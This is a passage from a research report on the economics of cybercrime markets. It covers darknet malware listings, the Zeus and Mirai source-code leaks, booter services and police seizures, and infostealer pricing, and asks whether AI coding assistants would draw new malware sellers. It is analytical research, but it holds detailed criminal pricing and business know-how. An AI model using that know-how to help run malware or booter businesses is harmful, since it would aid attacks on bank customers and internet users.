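Darknet markets are websites on anonymous networks where strangers buy from listings, mostly of drugs, and leave reviews. They usually provide escrow and require much less of a new seller than RuMarket did. In *Plug and Prey?*, Van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues (2018) used these markets to find out which inputs to cybercrime had become commodities. They reasoned that a standardised product can be sold to a stranger, while a specialised one needs a continuing relationship, so any commodity should appear on these sites.

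The study selected 44,060 listings of digital and miscellaneous goods from eight markets' data for 2011 to 2017. A classifier trained on hand-labelled examples sorted the listings into categories, with about three-quarters of test cases classified correctly. The study used the number of reviews as a minimum count of sales. The table gives its results for five categories, with revenue per seller calculated from its totals.

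| Category | Sellers | Total revenue | Revenue per seller | Median price | Median life of a listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash-out (mainly stolen card data) | 2,076 | $7,864,318 | $3,788 | $14.85 | 0.7 months |
| Malware | 162 | $57,598 | $356 | $5.45 | 1.0 months |
| Remote-access tools | 65 | $16,070 | $247 | $5.41 | 1.4 months |
| Botnets (networks of infected computers) | 79 | $46,904 | $594 | $14.73 | 0.6 months |
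| Exploits | 75 | $17,603 | $235 | $5.26 | 0.4 months |

The average malware seller took in $356 over the whole period, enough to pay for a little over two months of Magpie at $150 a month. Malware at about $5 a copy could hardly get cheaper, and opening a shop was easy, yet the trade was tiny. But Van Wegberg and colleagues note that subscriptions and affiliate programmes don't suit these sites well, so the more serious malware sellers were probably elsewhere. They also missed some sales on AlphaBay, the largest market, where they estimated sales of all goods at $223 million. In a complaint, the US government put deposits there at about $450 million, which they think is somewhat too high.

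Just under 10% of sellers of cybercrime inputs made 80% of the revenue. These 174 sellers averaged about $40,000 each, and the largest made over $1.1 million. Cash-out made up 93% of the revenue, so these figures are weak evidence of how concentrated malware sales were.

The number of sellers on these markets grew faster than the number of listings. Some of the growth in sellers probably comes from double counting, since sellers commonly kept accounts on several markets at once.

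Forums show a similar imbalance. *Turning Up the Dial* (Vu, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) follows one forum's market through a set-up period, a stable period and the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. At first many people made one-off deals, but within a few months of the forum making its contract system compulsory, trade was concentrating around a small group. According to the University of Cambridge, where the team worked, about 5% of users were involved in around 70% of transactions. This figure counts buyers as well as sellers, so it isn't comparable with the share of revenue on darknet markets. Most of the contracts were for exchanging currency, so they again provide little evidence about malware.

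In *Measuring Cybercrime as a Service (CaaS) Offerings in a Cybercrime Forum*, Akyazi, van Eeten and Gañán (2021) built a classifier to track supply and demand for criminal services on a forum over time. Demand matters because offers could rise either to serve new customers or because more sellers are competing for the same customers. Entry would probably lower prices only in the second case.

### How long newcomers last and what a name is worth

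The studies offer the weakest evidence on how long sellers stay in the market. Van Wegberg and colleagues measured how long darknet listings lasted, but a seller can replace a listing without leaving the market. Allodi measured the time from an advertisement's first appearance on RuMarket to its last reply. Half the exploit kits were still drawing replies after 500 days, while the median for standalone exploits and malware packages was about 220 days. The difference between 220 days on RuMarket and one month on the darknet markets might mean that vetted sellers last longer, but replies don't measure sales, and the two places sold different products.

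To measure survival properly, a researcher would have to follow everyone who started selling in a given year until they stopped, and link the accounts of those who changed names. Neither study did this. Forums make it harder when they delete posts. Campobasso and colleagues found signs that five forums had deleted posts by people in their sample, so the record may be missing some of the most important sellers.

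*Turning up the Dial* reports that newcomers built trust through small currency exchanges before moving on. On RuMarket, many new exploit sellers were already forum members. Only 18% published their first package on the day they registered, and 32% had been members for at least a year.

It is also unclear whether reputation earns a higher price. After controlling for the exploit's age and the software it attacks, Allodi still found large price differences between sellers. A seller one standard deviation above the average charged about 3.5 times as much for a comparable exploit. Reputation could explain some of that difference, but so could better code or different customers, and the model covers only 39 exploits. Allodi recorded how long each seller had been registered but did not test whether this affected the price. A better test would track what one seller charges for the same product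 as good reviews accumulate.

### Whether cheap code gets a seller in

This suggests that AI could remove the cost of writing code without reducing the distrust newcomers face. In the earlier invented example of a stealer that gains customers slowly, the seller took ten months to repay a $4,000 build cost with ten new subscribers a month. If distrust halves recruitment to five a month, repayment takes 20 months and the seller runs up $22,500 in losses along the way. At the faster rate, even a $40,000 build cost took only 17 months to repay. The added distrust therefore more than cancels the benefit of a 90% fall in development costs in this example.

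But the trust barrier mainly keeps out strangers. Someone who has sold stolen accounts on a forum for years has a reputation but may have no malware to sell, and an AI coding tool could supply it. The waiting times on RuMarket suggest that such people already make up a good part of the new sellers. If malware becomes cheaper to develop and many new sellers enter the market, they might largely be existing forum members who previously sold other things. That would increase the number of malware sellers without adding many criminals.

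Cheaper development could also help unknown sellers put up the deposits that earn buyers' trust. A developer who saves $36,000 on the first version can easily afford an $1,800 deposit. If competition also lowers subscription fees, a dishonest seller can steal less from each customer, so forums could accept smaller deposits.

On the other hand, some evidence of trustworthiness may become less reliable. Some forums ask new sellers for samples, and a working product has been fairly good evidence of skill because it was hard to make. Campobasso and colleagues cite work by the sociologists Diego Gambetta and Jonathan Lusthaus, who observe that criminals trust signals most when they are hard or expensive to produce. If anyone can generate a convincing demonstration in an afternoon, buyers will have to rely more on deposits and past dealings. New sellers would then find it harder to enter the market,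 even though they could now write the software.

Many more poor products might even concentrate the market. Suppose a working infostealer is worth $200 a month to an affiliate, and a bad one is worth nothing. If one in five unknown sellers is bad, the affiliate will pay an unknown seller at most $160. If three in five are bad, the limit falls to $80, while a seller with a proven record can still charge up to $200. A good reputation is then worth $120 a month instead of $40, and honest newcomers have to accept lower prices because of other sellers' bad products. Established sellers would also have more reason to invest in their reputations, as in Sutton's quality race.

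Herley and Florêncio's two tiers fit this argument, but several things could weaken it. Rippers who never deliver anything don't spend money on development, so making it cheaper shouldn't attract more of them. It would mostly add sellers whose products work badly, which affiliates can discover within a month. Newcomers can offer a cheap first month, as crypter sellers do, and charge full price afterwards. Forums that vet sellers may keep out most of those with bad products. AI could also improve honest newcomers' software enough to reduce the share of bad products.

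The concentration that Vu and colleagues observed is weak evidence for the argument because it coincided with a compulsory contract system. Contracts may have made good traders easier to identify, which would draw business to them even if the number of bad sellers had not risen. A fairer test would compare new and established sellers' prices after code becomes cheaper. If the argument is right, newcomers' prices should fall while established sellers' prices stay the same, and an average of all advertised prices would wrongly suggest that the whole market had become cheaper.

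## The Zeus source code leak of 2011

In May 2011 the complete source code of Zeus, then the leading banking trojan (malware that steals from online bank accounts), appeared on several criminal forums, free to anyone who found it. For anyone able to adapt the code, build cost fell close to zero while the other costs stayed the same. The leak is therefore close to a natural experiment, an unplanned event that changes one factor much as a researcher would in a deliberate experiment.

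### The market before the leak

Zeus appeared in 2007 and came with a builder and a control panel. It could alter a bank's web page inside the victim's browser, for instance to ask for a PIN or hide a withdrawal. The instructions for each bank, called webinjects, came in a separate file that criminals shared, sold and stole.

*Configuring Zeus* (Hutchings and Clayton, 2017), a study of 65 messages from nine forums, quotes a 2009 advertisement offering the builder for €3,500 (about $4,400 at the time). By late 2010, a licence with all the extras cost up to $10,000, according to the journalist Brian Krebs (Krebs on Security, 2011). Older or reduced versions circulated for free and helped to advertise the paid one.

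The author of Zeus, known as Slavik, sold it to private groups through intermediaries. Its main rival was SpyEye, which was programmed to remove Zeus from the computers it infected. SpyEye's developer, known as Harderman or Gribodemon, sold it directly to buyers on forums. In October 2010 Harderman announced that Slavik had retired and given him the Zeus code for free, so that existing customers would still get support. Krebs on Security's *SpyEye v. ZeuS Rivalry Ends in Quiet Merger* (2010) reports that members of an exclusive forum wanted fewer hackers to be able to afford SpyEye, and that Harderman talked of perhaps doubling the price, to several thousand dollars. A few months before the leak, the market seemed to be heading towards fewer sellers and higher prices.

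The source code lost most of its value before it became free. In February 2011 a forum member put it up for sale, and the head of technology at the security company Seculert guessed it could fetch at least ten times the price of a licence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Zeus source code* treats $100,000 as the actual asking price and reports that the price fell to $5,000 within a few weeks. Parts of the code turned up on a file-sharing network in April, and the rest followed in May.

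Pandemiya, a trojan that went on sale in February 2014, gives a better idea of how much work the leak saved. It did much the same job as Zeus but shared none of its code. Lemos (2014), in *Alternative to Zeus Trojan Could Pose Future Threat*, reports that Pandemiya's lone developer spent nearly a year on it and wrote 25,000 lines of code.

### What people built from the code

The first new kit made from the leaked code was Ice IX, which security researchers had noticed by August 2011. Its author promised major improvements and charged $600 for a version tied to one control server, or $1,800 without that restriction. Kaspersky's Securelist article *Ice IX* compares the cheaper version with the free leaked code and describes the kit as a fraud. The kit's author had switched on a feature already present in the leaked code, removed a minor one and renamed some settings.

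Others rented out Zeus itself. Hutchings and Clayton found an advertisement from shortly after the leak for a hosted copy with webinjects and 1,000 infected computers. The price was $250, including the first month, and $50 a month afterwards. Established criminals also used the code. eWeek's *Malware With Zeus Bank Fraud Features Discovered in the Wild* reports that in August 2011 researchers found pieces of it in Ramnit, a computer worm that had been spreading since January 2010.

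The table lists the main descendants in order of appearance.

| Product | First seen | Advertised price | What it added to Zeus | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted Zeus | Shortly after May 2011 | $250, then $50 a month | Hosting, setup and 1,000 infections | Unknown |
| Gameover Zeus | July 2011 | None; private | A network with no central server to seize | International takedown in 2014 |
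| Ice IX | By August 2011 | $600 or $1,800 | Almost nothing at launch | Unknown; still in use in 2013 |
| KINS | December 2011 in private, 2013 on sale | $5,000, with modules up to $2,000 | Minor features, some to hinder analysis | Users were leaving by July 2013; builder leaked in June 2015 |
| Citadel | January 2012 | $2,399 plus $125 a month; $3,391 by October 2012 | Google Chrome support, screen video, a customer portal and regular updates | Left semi-open sale in December 2012; Microsoft takedown in 2013; two developers jailed |

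Few of these were newcomers to crime. Investigators believe Slavik ran Gameover, and he already had the code, so the leak can't have made Gameover cheaper to build. KINS started as the private tool of a group that had been attacking Dutch banks with Zeus since before the leak, according to Fox-IT's *Analysis of the KINS malware* (2013). This fits the earlier suggestion that cheap code mostly helps people already in cybercrime.

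Some beginners lacked the skill to run Zeus even when the source code was free. One member of a forum in Hutchings and Clayton's study had built a copy that seemed to infect a test computer, but the computer never showed up in the control panel. The member saw no sense in paying for criminal hosting until the program worked, and asked other members to join forces.

Free code also made it easy to pass off an old product as a new one. The seller of KINS said it was not a modification of any other malware, but Fox-IT found that it was Zeus with small additions. Krebs on Security's *Haunted by the Ghosts of ZeuS & DNSChanger* (2013) describes buyers who worried about paying for an old kit sold as new. A leak worsens the lemons problem because it lets sellers offer a working product that is worth no more than the free version.

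### Why Citadel could charge more

Citadel started from the same free code as Ice IX but cost more than twice as much. A customer who bought it in January 2012 and paid rent for twelve months spent $3,899, including $1,500 in rent. A module for updating the malware when antivirus programs began to detect it cost another $395, plus $15 per update.

Citadel's developers used customer support as a selling point. In an advertisement that Krebs on Security (2012) quotes at length, they warned that without support, products like it become "a piece of junk on your hard drive". Customers got a portal where they could report bugs, follow repairs and vote on new features. If enough of them wanted a module, they paid half its price as a deposit and the programmers started work. *Citadel Developers Restrict Malware's Availability on Underground Markets* (Prince, 2012) explains that the monthly fee was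 compulsory and that customers who stopped paying lost access to updates.

By October, 17 months after the Zeus code became free, Citadel's developers had put out a sixth release and raised the basic price by 41%, to $3,391. An older version of Citadel also leaked at the end of that month, while the newest stayed on sale, according to Malwarebytes' *Citadel* (2012). Anyone who kept paying after that was paying for what the developers had added since the leaked version and for future updates.

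Buyers seem to have preferred Citadel to the cheaper Ice IX. Dell SecureWorks (2014) analysed samples of the main banking trojans throughout 2013 and found 311 encryption keys for Citadel and 92 for Ice IX. Each key corresponds roughly to one botnet, so Citadel had more than three times as many botnets, although some of them probably ran on leaked copies. Dell SecureWorks also judged Citadel's development to be robust and Ice IX's to be weak.

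Support and updates therefore probably account for much of the premium. The evidence isn't enough to separate their effect on price from that of Citadel's extra features, which arrived in the same releases, and all the prices are asking prices. But original code didn't sell for more. Pandemiya took nearly a year to write and was priced at $1,500, or $2,000 with plug-ins, which was less than Citadel's developers had charged for improving somebody else's code.

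In February 2012, researchers at the security company Damballa saw a few criminal groups switching from SpyEye to Ice IX. *Ice IX Rising Against SpyEye* (2012) attributes the switch to Ice IX being much cheaper and actively maintained. By then, SpyEye's builder had leaked, resellers were flooding forums with cut-price copies, and its author was concentrating on a few trusted customers, so even a mediocre product could win business if its seller still responded to buyers.

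Good customer support was also expensive to provide and put sellers at risk of being caught. Krebs on Security (2017) says support is often the most time-consuming and costly part of selling malware, and credits Citadel's portal with shifting some of that work to customers. In June 2012, FBI agents posing as customers bought several licences, reported a flaw in the control panel and traced the people who opened their screenshot of it. That led them to Mark Vartanyan, a programmer who was uploading repairs to the product. In 2017 a US court sentenced him to five years in prison.

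The developers had already begun to restrict sales in July 2012, when they announced that new buyers would need an existing customer to vouch for them. RSA, a security company that followed Citadel closely, thought this might be a marketing stunt, but also saw good reasons for it, since more customers mean more support work, more copies in the hands of antivirus companies and eventually more arrests. Citadel's cost for each extra customer seems to have risen as the business grew, which doesn't happen in the Salop model. Rising costs would make a successful seller stop expanding or raise prices even if rivals could get the code for free.

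By December, after about eleven months of general sale, Citadel's spokesperson had taken it off the semi-open market. Development continued, and Vartanyan, one of its programmers, was still working on it in June 2014, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian Citizen who Helped Develop the "Citadel" Malware Toolkit is Sentenced*.

Other sellers did not fill the gap quickly, as they should have if free code had made entry easy. RSA saw criminals hunting for a replacement and offering to finance one jointly. In 2013, two years after the leak, KINS went on sale at $5,000, almost 50% more than Citadel's last advertised price. Threatpost's *KINS Banking Trojan a Successor to Citadel?* lists technical support among KINS's attractions. KINS customers were soon moving to another Zeus variant, so the high price may have been due more to the shortage of sellers than to the product itself.

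When the Kronos trojan appeared at $7,000, IBM's *New Trojan from the Russian Underground* noted that most malware was selling for a few hundred dollars or less, and that some was free, which it attributed to source code leaks. The average price would have fallen after 2011 even though the best-supported trojans still cost thousands.

Whether prices at the top fell depends on the starting point. Citadel's launch price was 76% below the $10,000 that a full Zeus licence could cost in 2010. A first year of Citadel, including rent, was only 11% cheaper than the €3,500 builder of 2009. SpyEye probably cost about the same as Citadel or less, since doubling SpyEye's price would have brought it to several thousand dollars.

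### Did more criminals start using Zeus?

The leak made Zeus cheaper for users and lowered the cost of entry for sellers. Rashid (2011) reported the leak under the headline *Zeus Source Code Leak Means Even More Banking Malware*, and several security companies also expected attacks to increase.

In *Why Them?*, Tajalizadehkhoob, Asghari and colleagues tested this forecast with 10,673 files of attack instructions that Fox-IT intercepted between January 2009 and March 2013. They used encryption keys as a proxy for botnets. Counting only botnets that had disappeared by the time of the leak, an average of 48 a month appeared in the 28 months before it. In the 22 months after the leak, an average of 33 new botnets a month appeared, about 30% fewer. The number of websites under attack didn't grow either. It averaged 601 a month over the whole period but varied considerably, with a standard deviation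 of 172.

Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues conclude that something other than malware was limiting the attacks, and suggest money mules, the people who receive stolen funds and pass them on. A security architect at a multinational bank told them that the bank considered recruiting mules its attackers' most expensive problem. Instead of blocking fraudulent transfers immediately, the bank had begun letting them run until it could identify the mule, so the criminals lost a mule with each attempt. Free code doesn't give criminals more mules. Attackers were also reusing webinjects with few changes both before and after the leak, which suggests that development costs had been low all along and weren't what limited the attacks.

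These figures have a serious gap because few of the intercepted files came from the newer variants. A criminal who moved from Zeus to Citadel would mostly disappear from the data. Dell SecureWorks's 2013 counts include 542 keys for Zeus itself and 403 for Citadel and Ice IX together. If the Delft data had missed the variants entirely, and if they had been as common throughout as they were in 2013, the true figure after the leak would be about 57 botnets a month instead of 33, a rise of about 20% instead of a 30% fall. This correction is generous, since Citadel didn't exist for the first eight months, but the fall may not be real. Even the corrected figure doesn't suggest a flood of new attackers.

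The number of keys is also a poor measure of the number of operators. Operators usually get a new key when somebody shuts down their botnet, so one persistent criminal can be counted several times. More than 60% of the keys in the data were active for a single day.

### Separating the leak from other causes

Slavik announced his retirement seven months before the leak. Zeus lost its developer and its regular updates, so its use might have declined anyway, and the free code may have kept it in use. This casts doubt on before-and-after comparisons, which assume that the earlier rate would have continued without the leak. Slavik also did not retire as fully as it appeared. If he went on to run Gameover, the change was a rebrand, like the move from Ryuk to Conti.

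Police and industry action overlapped with both events. Arrests of Zeus users in several countries coincided with Slavik's announcement in October 2010. Microsoft added Zeus to its malware removal tool the same month and cleaned almost half a million computers, and in March 2012 it led a seizure of Zeus servers. Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues saw only a brief dip around the seizure, and the number of active botnets had started to decline well before it. But they could not measure how many people the arrests deterred, and fear of arrest could also explain why sellers withdrew. SpyEye's main author was caught while travelling through the United States and sentenced to nine and a half years in prison.

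Online banking was spreading over the same period, which should have produced more attacks even without the leak. This makes the lack of a clear increase more striking. Better bank security could have offset the growth, although attackers facing many new defences would presumably have rewritten their webinjects more often.

*Zeus Sourcecode Leak Opens Up New Crimeware Markets* (Hoffman, 2011) reports that some researchers thought the leak could have been a strategic move to revive demand for more advanced versions and for webinjects. If so, its timing depended on the state of the market it was meant to change. It is also unclear when the code should count as leaked, because Harderman had it by October 2010 and others could buy it cheaply by spring 2011.

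The comparison can rule out a large and immediate jump in the use of Zeus itself. It is much weaker evidence about the number of sellers, because the botnets belonged to the sellers' customers and nobody seems to have counted sellers consistently before and after May 2011. It also can't show what banking trojans would have cost if the code had stayed private. Estimating that would require the prices of similar products whose code had not leaked, and those prices vary widely. Pandemiya cost $1,500, while the full kit of another trojan, Carberp, went on sale for $40,000 in late 2012, according to MalwareTech's *Carberp source code, days away from full leak* (2013).

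## Booter services and the Mirai source code leak

A booter, which its owner usually calls a "stresser", is a subscription service for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a victim's internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Many customers are gamers who want to knock an opponent offline, and some are teenagers trying to disrupt an online exam. Booters are easier to count than sellers of banking trojans because they operate from public websites.

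Booter operators copy a lot of their software. Collier, Thomas and colleagues point out in *Booting the Booters* that the source code of many booters has leaked, and that they always find similar lines in it for displaying user and attack counts. Anyone willing to start from a leaked version can therefore build a booter for almost nothing. Because the code leaked piecemeal, we can't cleanly compare the market before and after, but we can see what it looks like after years of cheap code.

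### Prices, customers and market shares

In 2019 a month of attacks typically cost $10 to $20. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Evidence based policing (of booters)* put the price at around $20 in December 2022, for as many ten-minute attacks as the customer wanted. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) gives the same figure, with basic packages starting at a few dollars. These are asking prices for packages that may differ, but they show no sign of a collapse in price.

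At these prices a booter needs many customers, and most booters earn very little. The operators of vDOS, a leading booter until police arrested them in September 2016, made more than $600,000 in two years, according to Brian Krebs. That is about $25,000 a month, or the equivalent of 1,250 customers paying $20 each, although the site's leaked database listed tens of thousands of users.

About three-quarters of booters publish a running total of their attacks, which gives a rough idea of market shares. Operators could invent these numbers, but Collier and colleagues ran statistical tests on the ten busiest sites and found that their totals varied as genuine counts do. Three booters led the market in late 2018. The largest provider carried out 30,000 to 50,000 attacks a day, according to Professional Security. In 2022, two booters accounted for over half of the attacks that booters reported.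 Free code had therefore not produced a market of many sellers of similar size.

Booter lifetimes are harder to establish. Collier and colleagues recorded closures every week but searched for new booters only at irregular intervals, so they could not measure entry. A rough estimate is possible from the work of Vu and colleagues, who followed 207 booters over two years. The 48 that police seized in December 2022 were half of those then operating. If the market held about 96 booters throughout, the other 111 must have arrived as replacements, at between four and five a month. About 5% of booters would then have closed each month, giving an average life of about 21 months. The true average is probably shorter, because researchers miss some of the sites that open and close quickly.

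### Running a booter once the code is free

The study *Cybercrime is (often) boring* draws on eleven interviews about running booters. One operator said "creating a stresser is easy" and that the tricky part was providing the power, meaning the capacity to send enough traffic. This capacity can come from a botnet or from misconfigured servers that attackers trick into sending traffic to the victim. The operator described long sessions scanning for such servers and filtering the results.

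The largest booters also rent dozens of servers. Someone has to configure and secure them, and move everything when a hosting company throws the booter out. Few competent people are willing to do this work, and a booter can quickly lose its reputation when one of them leaves. Customers notice any interruption. In one chat channel, an operator apologised for a week of outages, blamed the hosting company, promised new servers within 48 hours and gave everyone an extra day on their subscription.

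Collecting payments can be just as difficult. After PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11% of the vDOS customers who had paid through PayPal switched to Bitcoin. vDOS probably remained profitable, but a rival with better software but no convenient payment method would have struggled to win those customers.

Some operators liked the work at first because they could do it while playing video games. Others got bored, and one left after almost a year, having "lost all motivation". Cheaper code doesn't prevent this kind of exit, but AI might. The interviewers found that operators had mostly not automated their routine work because they lacked the technical skill, which a coding assistant could partly supply. If AI took over this work, booters could last longer, as Asplund and Nocke's model suggests. AI would help less with finding a host or payment company willing to deal with booters.

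These demands favour large booters. Customers gather around the few services that stay online, while less reliable ones open and close. Many newcomers avoid these demands by reselling attacks from a bigger booter. One operator estimated that more than twenty other sites depended on theirs, and another got 70% of their attack capacity from elsewhere. After the 2022 seizures, Vu and colleagues observed the automated requests that resellers and other customers were still sending to seized booters. Ten suppliers accounted for 97% of these requests. Free code makes it easy to open another booter, but many booters sell the same supplier's attacks, so the number of brands overstates the number of independent producers.

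### Police seizures and how soon services returned

When police seize a booter's web address, the operator usually keeps the code but loses contact with many customers. A leak instead gives rivals the code but not the customers.

Collier and colleagues measured the effect on attacks using decoy servers that booters tried to exploit. They fitted a model with a rising trend and seasonal variation to the weekly attack counts, then estimated how far attacks fell below the expected level after each event. For the seizures of December 2018, the coefficient was −0.393, which means attacks were about 32% lower than expected (e^−0.393 ≈ 0.68). Vu and colleagues applied the same method to four datasets for the later rounds.

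| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration | Effect on the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016: HackForums closes its booter section | 30% | 13 weeks | Booters lost their main place to advertise |
| April 2018: police close Webstresser, the largest booter | 21% | 3 weeks | Some small booters disappeared; little lasting change |
| December 2018: FBI seizes 15 web addresses | 32% | 10 weeks | Two of three leaders closed; the third reached about 60% of the market |
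| December 2022: police seize 49 addresses | 20–40% | About 6 weeks | 25 of 48 booters returned; the two largest kept their position |
| May 2023: police seize 13 addresses | No significant fall | None | All 11 booters returned |

Half of the 25 booters that came back after December 2022 returned within 19 hours. In May 2023 the median return time was 42 hours, and nine of the eleven booters were returning for the second time. Most operators in both rounds chose an address very similar to the old one. They presumably kept their names so that old customers could find them, even though cheap code makes a damaged brand easier to abandon.

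Many customers did not follow booters to their new addresses, where visits after the first round stayed 80% to 90% below the level at the old ones. Casual visitors probably left first, so income may have fallen by less. Even so, a booter could be back online within a day and still have lost most of its audience. Of the 23 booters that never returned, all but two closed quietly. The operators of those two said they were giving up and tried to sell their domains and source code or find freelance work.

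Some customers could keep buying attacks after a booter was seized. A quarter of the internet addresses that visited a seized booter also visited at least one other, so some people already knew where else to go. But Collier and colleagues describe how a sudden influx of customers could overwhelm a small booter and stop its service working. This is the sort of bottleneck that Anderson and colleagues describe, and it limits how much a new seller gains when a large rival closes.

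The seizures had no consistent effect on concentration. When two large booters closed in December 2018, the surviving leader gained most. New booters appeared soon afterwards, but some lasted only a few weeks, and attacks did not start growing again until March 2019, when one of the seized booters returned under a similar name. In December 2022 the two largest booters survived and grew no faster than before. Smaller newcomers accounted for the recovery, and none won a large share. Code was cheap both times, so the difference probably depends on which sellers the police removed.

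Of these events, the closure of the HackForums section had the longest effect, even though it shut down no booter directly. The forum's owner closed the section after a phone call with an FBI agent. Customers lost a place to compare services and operators lost their best place to advertise, which suggests that operators found it harder to reach customers than to obtain code. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* explains that Britain's National Crime Agency later tried to exploit this weakness by setting up fake booters, partly to make customers worry that the next site they joined might belong to the police. New sellers then have to convince customers that they are neither police nor scammers.

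The percentages in the table are uncertain. Attacks often dip around Christmas, and two of the four data sets also recorded a significant fall in December 2021, when there were no seizures. Vu and colleagues therefore treat their estimate for December 2022 as an upper limit on the effect of the seizures. For 2018, a study of internet traffic by Kopp and colleagues found a smaller fall than Collier's team did, possibly because it covered too short a period to allow for seasonal changes. Neither Collier's team nor Vu's tracked prices through the seizures, so we don't know whether the remaining booters charged more. Police later carried out more rounds of seizures, including one of 27 booters in December 2024.

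### Mirai becomes free

Mirai's source code appeared on HackForums on 30 September 2016, four weeks before the forum closed its booter section. Mirai infects routers, security cameras and other connected devices, many of them protected only by a factory password, and uses them for denial-of-service attacks. Its author apparently released the code because they feared arrest and wanted an innocent explanation for having a copy.

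The number of versions rose quickly. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues) reports 1,028 distinct samples collected by February 2017. VirusTotal, a service to which people upload suspicious files, received 24 Mirai samples in the eight weeks before the release and about 570 in the four months after it, a rise from about three a week to 33. This exaggerates the growth in operators, because Mirai had become famous and one person can produce many versions.

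A better indication is the number of separate control networks. Antonakakis and colleagues found 33 groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure, though they could not prove that each had a different owner. Mirai botnets also attacked each other. When the researchers grouped control servers by the attack orders the servers sent, they found that Mirai had attacked 26 of the 93 groups. In October 2016, IBTimes UK's *Mirai botnet hackers unleash cyber turf war, enslave Chinese firm's surveillance cameras* quoted the chief security officer of the telecoms company Level 3 describing a "turf war" over devices.

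Mirai also removed rival malware from infected devices, including other versions of Mirai. A sample from the day before the leak already did this, and SpyEye had earlier done the same to Zeus. The leak increased the number of operators who had working malware to compete with.

### Many botnets, one pool of devices

In the Salop model, a seller can take only business from its rivals, but a botnet owner can also take devices that its rivals need to produce attacks. Economists call this a common-pool problem. The usual example is fishing, where cheaper boats bring in more crews but don't increase the number of fish in the sea.

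Suppose there are D vulnerable devices, each of which earns its controller v a month, and N equal botnets share them. Each botnet has D/N devices and earns vD/N. If a botnet has a fixed cost of F a month, free entry continues until vD/N = F, so

N = vD/F and devices per botnet = F/v

In an invented example, 300,000 devices each bring in $0.10 a month. If the monthly fixed cost of running a botnet is $3,000, ten botnets of 30,000 devices can break even. If the cost drops to $300, 100 botnets of 3,000 devices can. The number of botnets rises tenfold, compared with 3.2-fold in the Salop model, because this calculation holds the price of attacks constant. If competition also pushed that price down, fewer botnets would enter. In either case, the total number of infected devices stays the same.

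A botnet may also need a minimum size. If customers won't pay for attacks from fewer than 10,000 devices, the pool can support only 30 botnets, even if the code costs nothing. Fighting over devices also takes money and time. In the earlier contest model with k = 1, two equal rivals spend half of the market's income competing with each other, while 33 would spend 97% of it.

The measurements fit part of this account. Mirai held between 200,000 and 300,000 devices in September 2016, before the code was public. All versions together briefly held 600,000 in late November, but only about 100,000 by the end of February 2017. If 33 botnets had shared those 100,000 devices equally, each would have had about 3,000.

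The botnets that appeared after the leak varied widely in size. Antonakakis and colleagues estimated relative sizes from how often infected devices at one large American internet provider looked up each botnet's control servers. The original botnet peaked at about 58,000 lookups a day. The largest newcomer reached 61,000 and another 36,000, but the next two stayed below 10,000. The leak mostly added small botnets, but it did not prevent someone else from building one as large as the original, which lost its lead within weeks.

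Improving the code did not guarantee success. The largest newcomer's samples showed no sign of development, while another botnet whose owner kept adding passwords ranked only 19th of the 33. This counts against the theory that the best product wins, though passwords are only one aspect of quality and lookups at a single provider only partly measure success.

One improvement did increase the total number of infected devices, which peaked in November after some operators added a way into a different set of routers. The total fell again when the German provider Deutsche Telekom soon repaired its customers' routers. A developer who finds new devices to infect can avoid competing with other operators for a while, which makes original work more valuable when the basic code is free. If AI makes such discoveries cheaper, the total could grow, whereas making Mirai cheaper to copy would only divide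 the existing devices among more operators.

The decline to 100,000 had causes other than crowding. Infections on Telefónica Colombia's network fell by 98.5% between September and February, which suggests that the company took action. The vDOS arrests and the HackForums ban, both within a month of the release, were also changing the market.

This timing also makes the 30% fall in attacks after the ban harder to interpret. The decoy servers recorded attacks bounced off other people's servers, but only 2.8% of Mirai's attack orders used that method. Some customers or operators may have moved to Mirai and disappeared from the count.

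### The cost of holding on to devices

Operators of Mirai variants continued to compete for devices for years. Griffioen, in *Examining mirai's battle over the internet of things*, used 7,500 decoy devices to record 300 million attempted infections. Griffioen's thesis, *Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2022), includes the study and reports 39 variants competing for some 200,000 devices, an average of about 5,100 each. Devices often changed hands, either because a rival took over or because a restart removed the infection and left the device open to the next attacker. Operators copied passwords from their competitors' lists, and some specialised in the devices common on particular networks.

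Griffioen also found that Mirai and its variants would die out if their operators stopped infecting new devices from their own servers. Infected devices look for others to infect, but they don't infect enough to replace those that drop out. Botnet owners therefore had a recurring cost even though the code was free, much as booter operators with free software still had servers to maintain.

The pool of vulnerable devices has lasted. Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs*, written nearly ten years after the source code's release, reports that attackers still widely exploit factory passwords. New vulnerable devices keep replacing those that people repair or throw away, so the trade can continue even though the pool limits botnets at any one time.

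A botnet owner needs continuing control of a device, but an infostealer can copy a computer's passwords in a minute and leave them there for the next infostealer. Two infostealer sellers can therefore both profit from the same computer, at least until someone empties the victim's wallet or the victim changes the passwords. Competition for victims should limit entry less in the infostealer market than in the botnet market, and it would lower the value of each log before it lowered the number of infected computers.

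## The infostealer market before coding assistants, 2016 to early 2023

The infostealer market was already crowded when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *Info Stealers Overview 2022* (2023), by the security company Cyberint, reports more than 20 new infostealers that year. Most of them went on sale before ChatGPT, so a rush of new sellers in later years is not in itself evidence of an AI effect. To recognise such an effect, we need to know how the market behaved before coding assistants.

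### Products and their lifetimes

The table below covers the main products launched before 2022 and follows them to the end of February 2023. Many of the dates and prices come from KELA's *The Next Generation of Info Stealers* (2022) and DarkOwl's *Pardon Me While I Steal Your Cookies* (2022). Both companies monitor criminal forums. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Product | Launch | Early price | Later price | Code ancestry | Exit and cause |
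|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AZORult | 2016 | — | $100 (2018) | — | Late 2018; free copies had spread widely |
| Arkei | May 2018 | — | — | — | No date; new variants appeared in February 2022 |
| Predator the Thief | June 2018 | About $30 | $150, plus $100 for an add-on (2020) | — | By April 2020; authors began promoting Taurus |
| Vidar | November 2018 | $250, or $700 for the full version | $300 a month (2023) | Arkei | Still on sale |
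| Raccoon | April 2019 | $75 a week or $200 a month | The same (2023) | Rewritten in 2022 | Three-month break in 2022; still on sale |
| Oski | November 2019 | $70–100 | — | Arkei | July 2020; sellers vanished |
| KPOT | By February 2020 | — | — | — | — |
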